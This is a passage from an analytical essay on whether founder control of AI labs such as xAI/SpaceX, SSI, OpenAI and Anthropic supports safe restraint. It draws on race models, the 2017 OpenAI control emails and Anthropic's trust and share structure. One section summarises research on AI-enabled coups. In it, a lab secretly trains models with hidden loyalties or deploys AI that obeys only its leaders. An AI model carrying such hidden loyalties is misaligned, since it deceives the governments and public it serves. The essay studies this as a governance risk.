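A founder who pays for AI research with another business has more to lose in such a dispute. Merging with SpaceX gave xAI a source of money but also gave the government leverage over it, because SpaceX launches satellites for the US military and flies astronauts for NASA. If Musk refused a military use of Grok and the government responded as it did with Anthropic, an order covering every federal agency would threaten the rocket business that helps to pay for the AI.

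SSI sells nothing to the government, so it has no government contracts to lose. The Defense Production Act would be the more serious threat to a lab like that. Blacklisting punishes a lab for refusing, but an order to supply a model would take the decision away from the founder. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but never did, so neither court had to decide whether it allows such an order. If Sutskever announced that he had built a superintelligence and would not release it, some government would probably want to find out whether it could legally force him to hand it over.

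### When the founder changes

Founder control lets founders act on whatever they currently think, even if they now think an earlier promise was a mistake. Sutskever, for example, shifted towards releasing AI gradually and needed nobody's permission. A founder who expected superintelligence in fifteen years and now expects it in two might also change course, either becoming more careful because there is less time to make it safe or hurrying for fear that a rival will finish first. At an ordinary company, other directors could at least make the founder justify the change. Rivalry can also influence a founder whose beliefs haven't changed, as Grok's place in the app rankings seems to have influenced Musk.

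A founder's own financial interests can also create pressure to grow. At the expected listing price of $135, Musk's restricted SpaceX shares would be worth about $175 billion if the company met the conditions attached to them. Shareholders would not have to vote again on this large reward for growth.

Sutskever has a large stake in a competitor. He testified in May 2026 that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November. That is roughly as much as SSI has reportedly raised from all its investors. He will be extremely rich even if SSI never sells anything, and if he could find buyers for the shares, he could pay for a few years of research himself, as Liang did at DeepSeek. He also profits when OpenAI does well. If SSI released something that badly damaged OpenAI, the fall in the value of his shares would offset part of his gain. Restraint is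 therefore a little easier for him than for a founder whose whole fortune is in one lab.

#### What happens to the votes

Supervoting shares usually lose their extra votes when the holder sells them to an outsider. In the earlier example of a company with 1,100 shares, a founder's 101 ten-vote shares narrowly outvote everyone else's 999. If the founder sells them all, the buyer gets only 101 of 1,100 votes, or about 9%, so the sale doesn't transfer control. This helps safety by preventing a reckless buyer from acquiring the founder's power, but it also prevents the founder from selling that power to a careful buyer.

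SpaceX's Class B holders have the right to elect most of the directors, however few Class B shares remain. If Musk sold all of his to outsiders, the small group of remaining Class B holders would choose most of the board. By October those other holders had only about 110 million Class B shares, assuming Musk had sold none of his.

Some companies' charters convert a founder's supervoting shares into ordinary ones when he stops working there, while others let him keep the extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept their supervoting shares when they gave up their executive posts at Google's parent company in 2019. Ending a founder's control when he leaves prevents him from controlling a lab he no longer understands, but it also means that a founder who resigns over a dangerous project gives up the power to stop it.

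Charters also differ on what happens to the extra votes when the founder dies. Some convert the shares at once or after a few months, so the investors whom the founder kept out for years take control at a time nobody chose. Others let heirs or a family trust keep the extra votes, as SpaceX's exceptions for family and trusts appear to do. Inherited control is often weaker because it tends to be divided. If the founder in the example left the 101 shares equally to three children with the votes intact, each would have about 17% of the total. The children could outvote the other shareholders only if all three agreed, and any two could outvote their sibling with a third of the outside votes.

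A founder can avoid the split by leaving the shares to a single trustee with written instructions, for example never to vote for a board that would release a system before it passed certain tests. This arrangement relies on the trustee's judgement and on instructions written before the AI models in question existed. Instructions about how to vote one's own shares are legally safer than craigslist's poison pill, which restricted other shareholders, but they bind only whoever holds those shares.

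Serious illness may be harder to deal with than death, because no shares change hands. If Musk were too ill to run SpaceX, the company could replace him against his will only if whoever had the legal authority to act for him cast his Class B votes in favor.

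## Is one founder's restraint something to rely on?

A founder who is willing and able to hold back can't stop other labs from building the same system. And if the founder misjudges the danger, or cares more about power than safety, nobody else in the company can overrule them. Both problems would remain even if investors, staff and governments put no pressure on the founder.

### Why labs race even when they fear a disaster

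*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race in which a team can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

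A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working AI, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and that all have chosen the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

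*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*),

or at total safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Nobody in the model wants a disaster, and in the first example both teams would average twice the score if both took full precautions. They cut corners because neither can count on the other to be careful. The model has no investors, so founder control would not relieve any of the pressure it describes.

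*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that if finishing second is bad enough, labs race however large the possible catastrophe is. A catastrophe would hit every lab, whichever one caused it, so it cancels out when a lab compares racing with waiting. That is plausible for a lab that is sure a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, but a lab that expects its own delay to make the catastrophe less likely still has a reason to wait.

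### How much one careful lab can change

Suppose the first lab to build superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it is careless and a 5% chance if it is careful. If every lab is careless, the total risk is 20%. A careful lab with a 10% chance of being first lowers the total to 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.5%, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. But care takes time, and if the delay cuts the lab's chance of being first to 3%, the reduction is only 0.45 points. A founder who stopped work altogether would have no chance of being first and would not reduce the risk in this way.

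These calculations assume that rivals take the same risks whatever the careful lab does. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens when one team refuses to race, but we can calculate it from their assumptions. In the example, two teams each have a safety level of 0.5. If one commits to total safety and the other believes it, the second team is likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from cutting corners. Its best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the total risk falls from 50% to about 12%. The careful team also does better on average, because it still wins a third of the time and never causes a disaster when it does. If the second team does not believe the commitment and stays at 0.5, the risk falls only to about 44%.

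One team's restraint helps much less when there is a third team. If three racing teams each choose a safety level of one third, the risk is 67%. If one commits to total safety and the others believe it, the other two still race each other, and the risk falls only to about 50%, about the same as if the careful team had never existed. One founder's restraint therefore helps most when the lab has a single serious rival and can prove that it is being careful. Advanced AI has more than two serious competitors, and a lab such as SSI, which publishes no safety policy, gives its rivals little evidence that it is being careful.

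*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which labs choose how much compute to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research adds knowledge every month, so a slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, though it also spends longer with dangerous systems in use. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts at everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

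When only one lab in Gan's model adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Each lab still gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner and bears only a fraction of the danger its speed adds. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations, not estimates. Slowing down also wouldn't help in the model if the labs learned nothing from safety research, because the extra months would only prolong the danger.

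Six large AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to safety controls and audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies may move, so Gan expects it won't slow the race. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe in the model only from 75% to 53.6%.

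### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause even if its rivals carried on. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds a similar position in the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to take over the work of improving AI.

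The February decision to drop the pause commitments drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about AI. In November the Center for AI Safety cited it when organising a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November more than a thousand people had signed, including safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster.

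The race models largely support Anthropic's reasoning. If one of several leading labs pauses, the others keep going, and the lab that paused loses influence over what they do. But every lab can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody stops. A promise to pause also does little to reassure rivals if the lab can withdraw it when they get close.

Founder control would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the promise concerned its competitors, not its shareholders. A controlling founder could have kept the promise despite the competition, but could also have dropped it sooner without persuading anyone.

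### Could other labs follow?

Defenders of unilateral caution can reply that it helps mainly by influencing rivals. In the earlier example, a careful lab with a 3% chance of being first reduced the risk by 0.45 points. If its example also persuades rivals to be slightly more careful, lowering their chance of causing a disaster from 20% to 19%, the total reduction is 1.42 points, of which 0.97 come from the change in the rivals' behavior.

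In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the usual comparison of AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which is one reason it may not be in anyone's interest. If they are right, visible restraint should give rivals less reason to hurry, as it does in the two-team calculation.

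There is little evidence that technology companies copy one another's restraint. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon limited police use of face recognition about a year and a half after Google delayed its own product, but public pressure had grown by then, and Google's example may have made no difference. Rivals also have to see restraint in order to copy it. SSI has kept its work secret, and the rumours of August 2026 were about a breakthrough and an imminent launch, so a competitor who believed them would have had a reason to speed up.

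Restraint can also give governments time to make laws, but no more time than the lab's lead over its rivals. If its nearest rival is six months behind, withholding a model for a year keeps that level of capability off the market for about six months. A lab that is behind the leaders can't give governments any extra time. The founder would also need to tell lawmakers what the lab has built, so that they know their time is limited. Sutskever's argument that people must see powerful AI to take it seriously applies here too.

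A national law may not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that developers who abandon safety may get to superintelligence first. Few of those programmes could afford to compete with the leading labs today, but if one could, a lab's restraint would gain less time.

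A third benefit of founder control is that it could make an agreement between labs more credible to the other signatories. Investors can't vote out a controlling founder for signing it, and the founder doesn't need to win over a board. But the founder can abandon the agreement just as easily, so the other signatories would want inspections or penalties, which would make the agreement rely less on the founder's character.

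Governments are better placed than labs to impose penalties. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that can pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and examines when self-interest would lead them to a moratorium. That depends partly on whether a country fears losing the race more than it fears an AI that nobody controls. A founder who withheld a model and explained why might change how governments see the choice between pausing and racing, which would probably do more good than the delay itself.

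### What Sutskever and Brockman feared in 2017

Two of OpenAI's founders, Sutskever and Brockman, objected to giving one person control long before they had built anything close to AGI. In a September 2017 email, reproduced in full in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they warned that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. They answered that the negotiations had shown how important absolute control was to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also said he hated the job. They feared that as the company made real progress, he would decide to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary".

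Musk had also argued that Sutskever and Brockman's greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. They pointed out that Musk worried about Demis Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, when they could design one that ruled this out.

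They criticised Altman too, saying they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive and his stated reasons had changed. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years distract them from the question of control.

Musk called the message "the final straw". He suspended his funding and told them to either start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. In a second message, he said the deal they had been discussing was no longer on offer. He didn't answer the argument about control in either message.

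The two men were also negotiating over equity and jobs, so they could have been using a noble argument to improve their bargaining position. But in the same email they offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. Their argument required only that nobody could stop Musk if he changed his mind, not that he was a bad person. It applies equally to SSI, where Sutskever appears to have the kind of control he did not want Musk to have. He may have built in some check on himself, but he has not published one.

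### When a withheld model gives its owner power

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a founder who could command very capable AI might use it to take control of a country. Anyone who has seized a country by force has needed help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove the need for their help.

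Davidson and colleagues described several ways this could happen. The head of a lab or a government might openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. A lab's leaders might secretly train a model to serve their interests and then sell it to a government or an army that doesn't know about the hidden loyalty. Or a few people might keep the strongest systems for themselves and gain an overwhelming advantage in hacking, weapons design or planning.

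The argument depends on AI becoming able to do most of the work of a state or an army, and on those in charge of the lab wanting to use it that way. AI that capable looks less remote than it did in 2025, though few people would want to use it that way. But a founder who holds every vote has removed one safeguard, a board that could fire them. Staff could lose their influence too. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023 because the company was worth little without them, but a founder whose AI could do the employees' research would not have to worry about a mass resignation.

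Refusing to release a system does not necessarily reduce this risk. A founder who withholds a superintelligence from the public could still use it privately, and would then have the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warned about. Outsiders could not tell whether the founder had locked the model away or was using it every day. A cautious founder would limit their own access and let someone else check. Davidson and colleagues recommended audits for hidden loyalties, rules about what AI systems may help anyone to do, and giving several groups access to powerful capabilities.

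*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. But Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy can also reduce the danger, which rises when teams know more about who is ahead. In the two-team example, the risk goes from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is behind tries to catch up by taking fewer precautions. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs are safest when every lab publishes its findings at once.

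The two models differ because teams in the older one learn how strong their rivals are without becoming stronger themselves, while labs in Gan's model share the research itself, so none of them can get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private.

It is difficult for a founder to publish evidence of caution while keeping the lab's capabilities secret, because most tests for danger measure what a model can do. If a lab announces that it is withholding a model because the model can design a pathogen, rivals learn that such a model is possible. The founder could instead show the test results to a government body or an independent auditor bound to keep them confidential. They could verify the founder's caution without telling competitors how far ahead the lab was, though the public would have to trust whoever checked the results.

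### Would a group decide better?

Committees fail too. OpenAI's board had full legal authority in 2023 and lost control of the company within days. A group can decide too slowly, or its members can come to depend on the executives they are supposed to oversee. A controlling founder can cancel a release in an afternoon, and everyone knows whom to blame if it goes ahead, but that accountability is weak when nobody can remove the founder.

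An example with invented numbers helps to separate the arguments. Suppose any one person misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly judges 10% of safe ones to be dangerous.

| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One founder | 30% | 10% |
| A majority of three people | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three people | 2.7% | 27.1% |

If a disaster would be far worse than a delay, the last rule is clearly the best. It is also quick, since any of the three can stop a release without waiting for the others. Founder control gives one person both the power to stop a release and the power to go ahead alone, but a lab can stop a release quickly without giving anyone the second power.

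The table assumes that the three people make their mistakes independently. If they read the same briefings and own the same shares, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and three vetoes may be worth little more than one.

On paper, OpenAI has a form of outside veto. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But under an agreement with California's attorney general, a Safety and Security Committee within OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the commercial company.

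Many of the nonprofit's other directors do sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for them it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said outsiders can't easily judge how well such a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish very little.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has tried to insulate itself from investors without giving one person full control. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* points out that shareholders usually influence directors through pay as well as votes, because companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic wanted to commit to safety while still letting investors profit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It became a public benefit corporation and created a trust whose members are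 supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust's special Class T share lets it choose and remove four of the seven directors.

The trust's board majority depends on its seats being filled. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter then in force, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant by early October. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

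The trustees choose their own successors. In October there were four trustees and one empty seat: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a security policy expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than a safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that choosing so few people for such a task was "a gamble of sorts". The founders helped select the first trustees, which might preserve Anthropic's mission or make the trust less independent of the founders.

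#### Can the trust stop a release?

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions, but on terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Those decisions may or may not include releasing a model.

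The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers leave a decision about a dangerous model to the board. If the trust opposed a release, it might therefore have to persuade its directors to overrule Amodei, and replace them if they refused, and the model could be released before it succeeded.

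#### The founders' 50.1%

The supervoting shares that The Next Web had described as a plan became a single Class F share in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. Anthropic was to issue the share immediately before completing its stock-market listing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the listing had closed, with 1.127 billion ordinary shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

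Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share has no economic value and that new shares can't dilute its votes. However much Anthropic raises, its founders can't lose their majority through dilution, as the founder in the earlier example did after nine funding rounds with ten-vote shares.

No single founder controls Anthropic's Class F share. While all seven founders remain, four must agree on how to vote it. If a majority can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so those shareholders decide the matter. The founders are therefore insulated from investors in these votes only while most of them agree. Control could become much more concentrated if founders leave, because when only three remain, two of them can direct 50.1% of the votes. The share lapses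 once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, after the share lapses Anthropic will switch to a staggered board with three-year terms, the defence craigslist's owners used against eBay. That will slow investors who want to replace the directors they elect.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders are to receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. In the earlier charter, loops had found no way for shareholders to override the trust, but presumed that the trust's unpublished agreement contained one. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust could lose a dispute to a popular chief executive and loyal staff, as OpenAI's board did.

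| Lab | Who decides on a release | Who inside can overrule that | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk | Nobody | No way to correct his mistakes |
| SSI | Sutskever, by inference | Unknown | No published rules or safety policy |
| OpenAI | Altman or someone he designates | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board |
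| Anthropic | Managers; the board's role is unclear | The board, through directors whom the trust mostly chooses | The trust acts indirectly, and founders and employees may be able to overrule it |

Anthropic's design checks one person's mistakes or ambition better than founder control does. It is less certain that the design would produce restraint. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. Other experts Ortutay consulted thought the filing gave the company wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society.

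A long pause would be very costly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had before the listing and nearly 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of those commitments may be flexible or spread over many years, but Anthropic will still need a great deal of revenue to meet them, and neither the trust nor the founders can cancel them by a vote.
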